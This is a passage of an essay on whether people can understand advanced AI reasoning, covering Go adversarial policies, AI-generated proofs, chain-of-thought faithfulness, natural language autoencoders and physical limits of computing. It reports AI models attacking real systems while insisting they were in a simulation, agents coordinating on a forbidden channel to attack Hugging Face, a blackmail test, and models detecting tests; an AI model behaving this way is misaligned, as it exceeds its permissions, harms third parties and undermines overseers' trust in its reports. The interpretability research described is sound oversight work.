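It is less clear how much of the improvement came from understanding and how much from copying. When researchers had a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replay human games from the past 300 years, its choices matched the human moves more often in later games, with a steep increase after 2017. Players can produce such an increase by memorising the openings the program uses most. However, Shin and colleagues also found that players were making more original moves, and that originality was associated with better play. This suggests the players had learned something they could apply themselves, although a move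 copied from a program may also be new to human play.

People have also learned from one program how to beat another. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo without being good at Go in general. It let KataGo form a ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the ring. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

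Strong players had faced such programs for years without finding this weakness, but once a program had found it, a person could explain the idea in two sentences and use it at the board. This clearly meets Michie's ultra-strong standard, except that people wrote the explanation. It also shows that a strategy can be very hard to find but easy to describe. This supports the claim that people could not list a superintelligence's options in advance, but not the claim that those options have no short description.

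### New words for machine concepts

Chess players can discuss a "fork" or a "pin" because earlier players coined words for ideas they often needed. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words, or *neologisms*, for the concepts that AI systems use. Existing words can mislead people about these concepts. For example, researchers found a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name can lead people to assume that the network draws the same distinction they do, and a new word would help them remember that it may not.

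They consider the objection that existing words are enough, because a longer description can always replace a missing word. They concede that this may be true of any concept, but answer that long descriptions are cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time one came up, and could not form words like "houseboat". Despite the title, their argument is about compact descriptions, and leaves open whether English could express every machine concept at greater length.

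They also propose a way to teach a new word to a language model.

1. Add a made-up word to the model's vocabulary. The model represents every word as a list of numbers, so the new word needs a list as well, which can start with random values.
2. Collect prompts that contain the word. Pair each one with an answer that fits the intended meaning and an answer that does not.
3. Adjust the numbers for the new word, and nothing else in the model, so that the model favours the first answer over the second.
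4. Use the word in ordinary sentences.

The model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent, because the rest of the model stays fixed. Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Gemma, a language model from Google. When they asked in plain English for answers of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words, none of Gemma's answers fell in the requested range. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word trained on length, many more did.

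Another new word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7. If the right number was picked at random, Gemma had only about a 20% chance of guessing it within 100 tries, whereas guessing at random would have a 69% chance within ten. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

In both cases the researchers already had the concept and wanted to convey it to the model. In a third test, they started with Gemma's own standard for a good answer. Gemma scored its answers to a set of requests, and the researchers trained a word to represent that standard, using the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they then asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good.

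The second phrase also led Gemma to refuse a request for a tiramisu recipe on the grounds that it could not provide unsafe recipes. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so this was a bad answer by its own standard. A person could learn something from such cases about how Gemma scores quality, but would not need a new concept to state it.

In the later paper *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and other colleagues asked models to define the new words in English. One model had learned a word for incorrect answers and defined it as roughly a lack of complete or coherent answers. A model could easily invent a plausible definition, so the researchers used a *plug-in* test. They replaced the new word in a prompt with its definition and measured whether the answers still showed the trained behaviour. If so, the definition had captured at least part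 of the word's effect.

The plug-in test checks only whether a definition works on a model, not on a person. The researchers found "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that seem unrelated to the concept but have a similar effect on the model. Such a word would pass the test, but a human reader would learn nothing from it. Michie's standard would also require a test in which people read the definition and then try to predict the model's answers.

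Most of the concepts in these experiments, such as length and flattery, already have English names. The experiments show that a new word can communicate a concept between a person and a model, but a concept that people lacked would be a harder test.

### Proofs that people can check but not follow

In most chess and Go positions, the best available way to evaluate a machine's idea is to use another machine. Mathematics has a stricter standard, because a proof is valid only if every step follows from the ones before. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had proposed an upper limit on how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and the model constructed arrangements that exceed it.

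Anyone can understand the question, but the model's answer uses a specialised part of number theory. Nine mathematicians checked it and published a companion paper explaining it in more familiar terms. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) says that experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before other mathematicians could absorb it. Park distinguishes a proof, which is a product, from the capacity to understand it.

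OpenAI soon produced far more proofs than experts could treat this way. It published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, then released 722 manuscripts at once on 6 October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, leaving 719, and revised fourteen others.

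Many of the proofs also exist in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 300 main results with Lean versions, about 42% of the 719 manuscripts. For now, people have to check the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. AI systems can now translate proofs into Lean themselves, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described in November 2026, so the share with Lean versions should grow.

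Lean guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the formal assumptions. A person still has to check that the statement and assumptions are the right ones. Park describes two attempts to put the disproof of Erdős's conjecture into Lean. In one, the automated system filled gaps with placeholders that the software accepted although they proved nothing. The other was completed, but it assumed the two deepest results in the argument without proving them.

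A Lean proof can also differ from the proof that people read. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. If so, mathematicians who read the paper to learn why the theorem was true were studying an argument that Lean had not checked.

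Even if the Lean code matches the paper exactly, readers may not understand why the theorem is true. Like a tablebase, a Lean proof can make people certain of a result without giving them an idea they could use elsewhere. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians who met at the Royal Society on 29 October complained that AI companies had flooded the field with papers "almost impenetrable to human minds". One speaker, the Lean expert Kevin Buzzard, said the companies were doing only one part of the job.

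Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects reactions to the October manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other mathematicians. The physicist and mathematician Michael Douglas thought the release had begun a new era.

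A paper can be unreadable because it is badly written, because it is very long, or because it relies on ideas its readers lack. Only the last would support the argument from missing concepts, and the evidence so far points mostly to the other two. In at least one case, the obstacle was the presentation. Constantin Kogler, a researcher in Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had found in September. Bañuelos (2026) reports in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that when OpenAI published its own proof of the same conjecture, Kogler posted his paper four hours later and said it was much better.

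But if two people needed ten days for each of the 372 families, they would take about ten years to finish. Many pairs could share the work, though few people know enough about any one problem to take part. Meanwhile, the model can produce another result with three hours of computing, so mathematicians could fall further behind even if they could understand every proof.

Length alone can make a proof hard to understand. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The proof runs to 1,147 pages, and OpenAI has withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists agreed to coordinate study of another result from the same announcement, a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a proposed limit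 on how quickly any program can solve certain logic puzzles. Two of the three, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI had already released a Lean version of the disproof, so the specialists' task is largely to find out how the argument works and what follows from it.

The October manuscripts are also a selected sample. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem the model fails to solve. However, no report suggests that OpenAI chose results because people could learn from them. In that respect the manuscripts are a fairer sample than the chess concepts, and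 experts have found many of the manuscripts hard to read.

People can at least understand the claims. Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed certain problems itself, because the questions are so specialised or go against what experts believed, but they understood the questions well enough to be surprised by them. In all these examples, the machine's conclusion can be stated in human language, but the reasons for it are harder to understand.

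People can also use reasons they don't understand. Bañuelos reports that amateurs have used AI models to apply a method invented by the mathematician Youness Lamzouri, producing results they cannot follow themselves. If such a result comes with a correct Lean proof, other mathematicians can safely rely on it. A plan for running a power grid or ending an epidemic is harder to check this way, because someone would first have to state formally what counts as success and what facts the plan assumes. Park proposes that AI systems put the claims behind important decisions into a form that software can check, but acknowledges that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or the wrong objective.

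## How much of a language model's thinking can be put into words?

AlphaZero chose its moves without using language, so researchers had to infer its ideas from its games and activations. Most current language models provide part of the description themselves. Before answering a hard question, they write out their reasoning in ordinary language, sometimes for many pages, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. For example, a model asked to plan a trip might write that Friday's flight is cheaper but the hotel has no rooms that night, so Saturday would be better.

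The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini think *language agents* could make AI safer. These programs store their goals, memories and plans as English sentences and use a language model to decide what to do next.

1. A language agent writes its plan in English.
2. It consults that text when it chooses its next action.
3. So the text helps to cause what the agent does, as well as describing it.
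4. So someone who reads the text can learn what the agent is going to do.

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has a similar hope, which he calls "translucent thoughts". Models might be unable to work out the most complicated plans without writing down some of the steps, and people could read those steps even if they couldn't see the rest of the model's thinking.

In "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky argues that words capture only the surface of human thought and cannot fully express a general intelligence's thinking. He was arguing against the hope of building a powerful system purely by imitating human text, but the point also applies to reading such a system's plans. A chess master may say that a bishop "belongs" on a certain square without being able to explain how she knows, and a transcript of her remarks would not teach anyone to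 play like her.

Language models do only part of their thinking in words. To choose each word, a model passes the text so far through dozens of layers, computing new activations at each one, but it outputs only the word. The argument about language agents could fail at step 3, because the model might settle on an answer inside its layers and then write a plausible justification that has little to do with how it reached that answer.

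### Do the written reasons match the real ones?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reviews experiments on whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. When experimenters cut a chain of thought short or put mistakes into it, the model often gave the same answer, so in those cases the answer can't have depended on the steps they removed or changed. In other experiments, from 2023 and 2025, models followed a misleading hint in the question without mentioning it in their reasoning.

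The reasoning steps a model writes can differ from the ones it used, because training rewards it for reaching the right answer whether or not they match.

These results are weaker evidence against Roger's hope than they seem. A model planning a month of work probably needs its notes, but a model that can answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything doesn't need its chain of thought, so it is not surprising that its answer stays the same when someone edits the text.

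A case from 2026 is more worrying, because the models were carrying out long and complicated tasks. Pierucci and colleagues recount it from an investigation by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In several tests, the instructions described a simulated security exercise with no internet access, but a configuration mistake let the models reach real computers belonging to other organisations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence to the contrary. The attacks did not reliably stop when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, which casts doubt on the natural explanation that the model attacked them because it thought they were fake. Anthropic revised its account and warned against inferring what Claude "believed" solely from its chain of thought.

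A second Claude model concluded that it must be inside a complete replica of the internet. Anthropic judged that this reasoning was biased towards a conclusion that let the task continue. Tests on the models' inner states also gave weak evidence that the models said some things more confidently than those states warranted.

Sometimes the text is informative, but there is too much of it. Pierucci and colleagues describe another incident, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to use. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, but the volume made it hard to reconstruct what had happened.

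The reasoning may not stay in readable English either. Models write English because they learned from human text. In earlier experiments, researchers took simpler agents that communicated in human language and rewarded them only for completing a task. The agents' messages drifted away from ordinary language but remained useful to the agents. Pierucci and colleagues expect similar pressure whenever developers train AI agents to work together, since the agents only need to understand each other.

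### Translating activations into English

Whatever a chain of thought leaves out must still pass through the model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic for translating activations into English. The method uses a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, which is a pair of models, each adapted from a copy of the model under study.

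1. The model under study processes some text. The researchers record its activation, *h*, at one word and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. One copy, the *verbaliser*, receives *h* in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short paragraphs of English.
3. The other copy, the *reconstructor*, receives only the English and produces a list of numbers, *h*′.
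4. The closer *h*′ is to *h*, the better the English counts as a description.

A verbaliser writes nonsense when first given an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a *warm start* on examples. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce the guess from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the guess.

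The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with a score. The verbaliser writes descriptions of many activations, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that lead to close reconstructions. The reconstructor also learns to get closer to *h* from these descriptions. The score doesn't measure whether the text is true or readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers wrote garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore also penalise the verbaliser for straying far from the style it learned in the warm start.

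They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E|*h* − *h*′|² / E|*h* − *m*|²

Here *m* is the average activation, and E means the average over many activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that returned *m* every time, regardless of the English, would score 0.

Suppose there were only two activations, each with two numbers: (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.4) for the first and (0.4, 0.8) for the second, each squared error is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2. The score is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

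Real NLAs do about as well as this. The warm start alone typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score rises by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles, so progress is slow.

### What might the missing share be?

A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained. That gap has several ordinary explanations, so it doesn't show that 30% of the model's thinking has no English equivalent.

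One limit is the length of the descriptions. The verbaliser must describe an activation in fewer than 500 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, 500 of them carry at most about 8,300 bits. An activation of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 64,000 bits. Real activations are far from random, so they may need far fewer bits, but a few paragraphs are unlikely to recover every decimal place, even if English had a word for every concept involved.

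Another is that the NLA has not finished learning. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested what they could reveal throughout training. One test used models trained to keep a secret word. The NLAs improved at revealing the word for most of the training, so the information was available earlier, but the verbaliser had not yet learned to express it.

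The verbaliser may also leave out something useful because mentioning it doesn't help with the reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen to answer mathematics problems immediately, without written reasoning, and checked whether the NLA's description named a plausible method. The descriptions improved on this measure early in training and then got worse, although the reconstructions kept improving. Apparently, the verbaliser was using its limited space for other information that helped the reconstruction more.

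Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also consider the possibility that some information in activations is "unverbalizable". Their example is a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that switches it to different behaviour. Such a model may be unable to state its trigger even when other methods can detect it. But the trigger could be an ordinary phrase that anyone could write down, so English may be able to express information that a model can't put into words. An NLA could fail to describe an activation because the model can't verbalize the information or because English can't express it, and the score doesn't distinguish these causes.

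Even where the translation works, it is very long. The verbaliser produces up to 500 tokens for each token the model processes. A transcript of 10,000 tokens could therefore produce up to 5 million tokens of English, which would take a person about 250 hours to read and would cover only one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that running an NLA on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. In practice, they read a selection of the descriptions or have another model search them.

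Bazzani and Mossing tried to save work by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This worked well when the relevant information was present throughout the stretch, such as when Qwen was inventing the results of a check it could not run. It worked badly for the secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply.

### Is the English true?

Even a perfect score would not establish that a description was true. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that lists apologetic words the activation responds to, such as "sorry", and then interprets the activation as a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to produce the right numbers from the list of words alone. If so, the score could be just as good even if the interpretation were false.

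A police artist faces a similar problem. Suppose a witness describes a man's face and adds that he is a dentist. A good likeness would show that the witness described the face well, but not that the man is a dentist.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly tested this by deleting individual claims from the descriptions. Removing true claims about the text damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text damaged it more than removing unrelated false ones. True claims therefore helped the reconstruction more on average, but the effect was noisy. The test also covered only claims about the text, such as its topic, which anyone can check. No one has a comparable test for claims about what the model was doing with the text.

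An experiment on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed more clearly that an NLA can score well on reconstruction with false descriptions. For the warm start, the experimenters had Claude write deliberately false statements about each text, then trained the NLA as usual. It reached a score of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of an NLA with an honest warm start. But judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, and only 7.6% of the honest NLA's. One possible reason for the good scores is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and reconstruction seems to depend heavily on that word.

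Larger models appear to do better. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with about a quarter of claims about specific details. Given a passage on Korean history, for instance, an NLA might describe the subject correctly but name a chronicle the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes, and trust a claim more if it appears at several nearby words.

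There is nonetheless good evidence that the ordinary English meaning of the descriptions carries information. Two copies of a model could in principle have developed a private code in which odd word choices stood for numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. Translation would have destroyed a code based on particular English words, but the scores fell only slightly.

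Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found more support by doing arithmetic on activations. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and gave the result to the verbaliser. Across thousands of such analogies on four models, the verbaliser's description named the expected fourth word (here "queen") 80–87% of the time when they used the activations at the words themselves. It almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The verbaliser had not been trained on such combinations, so it must have learned something general about how activations relate to words.

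Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, although the model had not yet written the second line. The researchers then ran a stronger test, which was to change the English description and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match.

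1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house".
2. They ran the reconstructor on the original and the edited versions, and subtracted one result from the other.
3. They added the difference, suitably scaled, to the model's activation at the end of the line.
4. They let the model finish the couplet.

About half of the new lines ended in "mouse" or "house". Some of the others were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

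They also showed the model a line of code that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and adjusted the activation to match, it gave odd numbers much more often. But this behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

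Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a "latent belief" about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit shows only that the activation influences the choice. The edit would have the same effect whether the model had a belief, a stored instruction or a tendency towards even numbers. The difference matters for forecasting because a belief would affect many other decisions, while a narrow tendency might affect only this one.

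Descriptions that are often wrong can still be useful as leads. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, which led researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In another test, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. Without access to the model's training data, the investigator succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

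The hardest case is when a model suspects something but never writes it down. Anthropic's NLAs gave signs that Claude had recognised a test in 16% of runs of an exercise on destructive coding, although its output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% for a standard set of programming problems and under 1% for ordinary conversations. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic tended to lower the figures. Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but point out that it might be a reaction to artificial-looking text rather than a belief about being tested.

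NLAs can also miss a suspicion that the model has written down. In one scenario, researchers tested whether a model would blackmail an engineer after learning that the engineer was having an affair and was going to replace it. The model sometimes wrote that the scenario looked like a test, but even the NLA descriptions of activations right next to those words did not mention this suspicion.

Some mistakes may be fixable. Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions substantially more accurate by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they applied these rewards and penalties throughout training instead, the verbaliser learned to avoid false claims by being vague.

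Researchers tested how well several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, could predict whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. None did better than a forecaster who had only the transcript. An activation records one moment, while a policy determines what the model does in every situation it could meet, so even a true and complete description of an activation may not reveal what the model would have done in different circumstances.

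### The words a model is ready to use

An NLA can describe things about a model that the model itself would never mention. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the part of an activation that the model is ready to put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they found it by measuring how activations affect what the model later writes.

1. Take an activation at some layer and work out how a tiny change to it would affect the model's final layer, both at that word and at later ones.
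2. Average these effects over 1,000 varied texts. This removes effects that depend on one particular context.
3. Combine the average with the model's own table for turning the final layer into scores for words. The result is a list of numbers for each word in the vocabulary, which gives the *direction* that tends to make the model write that word, now or later.
4. Compare a new activation with all these directions and rank the words.

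In symbols, steps 1 and 2 compute a matrix

J = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*],

and, apart from some rescaling, the scores for the words are WJ*h*, where W is the table in step 3. Mathematicians call a matrix like J a Jacobian, so the researchers named their method the "Jacobian lens".

The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about an old painting, and used the lens to examine it as it copied. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" as the top word in several layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, a few layers later, "seven". None of these words appeared in the copied text.

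At most about 25 words are strongly active at any one time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the set of activations that can be built from that few word directions. They can split any activation into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder outside it. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

This small part has a large effect on the model's output. When researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

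The researchers also checked whether any other part of the activation could have the same effect. They split the model's full representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, which typically held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, even when they scaled both to the same strength. When they stopped the remainder from bringing the concept back into the J-space at later layers, the 5% fell to zero.

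Another experiment blocked the J-space altogether. According to Anthropic, Claude "still interacted normally" and could write fluent, grammatical text and recall simple facts, but it lost its higher-order functions. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This offers some encouragement to people who hope to read an AI's plans, because the unwritten reasoning that most resembles planning seems to pass through representations that have words attached.

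Thought in the other 90% can still be expressible in English. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, and the model supplied one. The word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when they asked the model which part of speech came next. So the model used a distinction that grammar books explain, even though it didn't have the word for it ready. Similarly, more than 90% of the model's representation of a familiar concept can lie outside the J-space, and people still know what the concept is.

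The lens also assigns directions only to single tokens, so it can miss a concept whose name takes several. It lists words without showing how they relate, so a reader who saw "dog", "man" and "bite" would not know who had bitten whom. An NLA produces whole sentences, but the Qwen experiments showed that many of them may be false.

An NLA's score is based on variance, which measures how much activations differ from one another, not how much those differences matter. If, as the J-space results suggest, less than a tenth of the variance can determine what a model reports, then the 20–40% that an NLA fails to reconstruct could contain something very important, or nothing that affects behaviour.

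### Looking for concepts that have no words

If part of a model's thinking has no equivalent in human concepts, methods that produce only English are poorly suited to finding it. A verbaliser produces English for any activation it receives, so a distinction that people have no concept for might appear as a series of contradictory descriptions. Pierucci and colleagues propose to search for such *xeno-representations* before asking what they mean. A candidate must pass three tests.

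- Researchers can find the same internal structure again and again across a defined range of texts.
- Changing it changes the model's calculations or behaviour in a reproducible way.
- The available ways of describing it in words give weak or unstable answers, even though the structure itself stays the same.

The second test needs careful controls, because disturbing almost any part of a model will change something. Pierucci and colleagues suggest comparing each disturbance with a random one of the same size. They also want researchers to look for candidates in one set of data and test them in another, because anyone who examines thousands of structures and thousands of possible effects will find striking coincidences.

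They then ask why researchers have so far found mostly familiar ideas inside language models, such as refusal, sentiment and the names of places. They compare this to the Fermi paradox, because a network could organise information in so many ways that it seems odd that nearly everything researchers have found resembles a human idea.

Researchers find familiar concepts in models partly because they mostly look for ideas they already have. A linear probe, like those McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero, requires someone to define the concept first. Even when a method doesn't start from a concept, researchers tend to judge it successful when people can label what it finds. The familiar results are therefore a biased sample, and we can't use them to estimate how common unfamiliar representations are.

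But language models also learn from text that people wrote, and further training rewards them for following human instructions. Pierucci and colleagues agree that this should make the models' concepts overlap heavily with human ones. On this explanation, researchers find familiar concepts because most of the models' concepts are familiar. Both explanations could be partly right, and the results so far don't show how much each contributes.

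The best place to look for distinctions that are hard to put into words may be systems that learn from something other than text. An electronic nose, for example, records how an array of gas sensors responds to the air over time. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that a network trained on such signals could learn stable distinctions that people have no everyday word for. That seems likely, though a chemist might still be able to explain these distinctions in terms of the gases involved.

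Pierucci and colleagues report no confirmed xeno-representation. In one case they imagine, a single feature responds to a false promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a program. People might call this "an expectation that gets overturned", but they suggest that the model could be tracking something more exact than this phrase describes. The phrase might still be accurate enough to predict when the feature would respond, which is often all a safety engineer needs.

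A confirmed case would be much better evidence than the counting argument, but it would be hard to recognise. The third test relies on people failing to find a description, and they may fail only because nobody with the right knowledge has looked yet. A team could study a structure for years without being able to describe it, then learn from a linguist that it tracks a feature of Turkish verbs.

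## What limits does physical law set on any agent?

Whether or not people have words for an AI's ideas, the AI must run on a physical machine and act in the physical world. Physics therefore limits how much it can compute, do and foresee. Existing technology already comes close to some of these limits, but others are so far off that they would hardly restrict a superintelligence.

### The energy cost of computing

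In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases a bit. The *Landauer bound* is

*kT* ln 2

per erased bit, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature it comes to about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

The MIT physicist Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* why erasing a bit can produce heat. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, so the information about its earlier value must go somewhere else. If that information goes into the random motion of nearby molecules, it becomes heat.

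Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested this with a memory made from a single microscopic particle that could sit in either of two wells. They erased the bit by forcing the particle into the same well wherever it started, and measured the heat. The more slowly they erased it, the closer the average heat came to the bound. The exact figure of *kT* ln 2 assumes two equal wells. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment with unequal wells in which erasing a bit could take less work than that.

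Today's chips use far more energy than this. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, rates a 100-megawatt data centre full of its current Rubin chips at 1.6 × 10^20 16-bit arithmetic operations a second, which is 1.6 × 10^12 per joule.

The Landauer bound applies to each bit erased, and each of these operations erases many bits. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, calculated how many operations per second an ideal computer could perform on 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses. It could perform about 7 × 10^21 if each operation erased only one bit, or about 10^19 with the multiplier circuits that chips use now. An ideal computer would therefore be between 300,000 and 200 million times as efficient as Rubin.

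Present technology can't close most of this gap. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines CMOS, the kind of circuit in nearly every computer chip. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to hold a bit reliably. Chips also have to charge long wires, and sending one bit across a chip takes about 200 million times the Landauer energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022, but they think the true figure could easily be five times higher or lower.

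The brain's efficiency is harder to estimate because nobody knows how much computing it does. Carlsmith thinks that 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second would plausibly be enough to match the brain, and that 10^15 is more likely than not enough. A Rubin data centre would need about 600 watts to perform 10^15 operations a second, about 30 times what the brain uses.

| System | Operations per joule | Kind of operation |
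|---|---|---|
| El Capitan supercomputer | 6 × 10^10 | 64-bit arithmetic |
| Rubin data centre | 1.6 × 10^12 | 16-bit arithmetic |
| Human brain, on Carlsmith's range | 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 | Arithmetic that would match its abilities |
| Estimated ceiling for CMOS chips | 3 × 10^14 | 16-bit arithmetic |
| Landauer bound | 3.5 × 10^20 | Erasing one bit |

The first and last figures come from Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, who warns that such rows are only roughly comparable.

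Biologists disagree about how close the brain is to the Landauer bound. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements showing that the blowfly visual system used about 5 × 10^−14 joules per bit, about 17 million times the bound. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* calculates that the human brain uses only 1.26 times the minimum power set by the bound. But it puts that minimum at 2.37 watts, which would require each of the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons to erase about 8 billion bits a second. Carlsmith estimates that a neuron fires at most about once a second, so the blowfly figure seems a better guide.

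The Landauer bound sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and a computer can in principle avoid most erasing. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If it outputs 0, the input could have been any of three pairs, so information has been lost. A gate that also passes its inputs along loses no information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that such *reversible* gates can carry out any computation. At the end, the computer copies out the answer and runs backwards to clear its intermediate results. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River, a chip that recovers part of its energy in this way. Ho and colleagues left such designs out of their estimate. Even a reversible computer makes some errors, and erasing them takes at least the Landauer minimum of energy.

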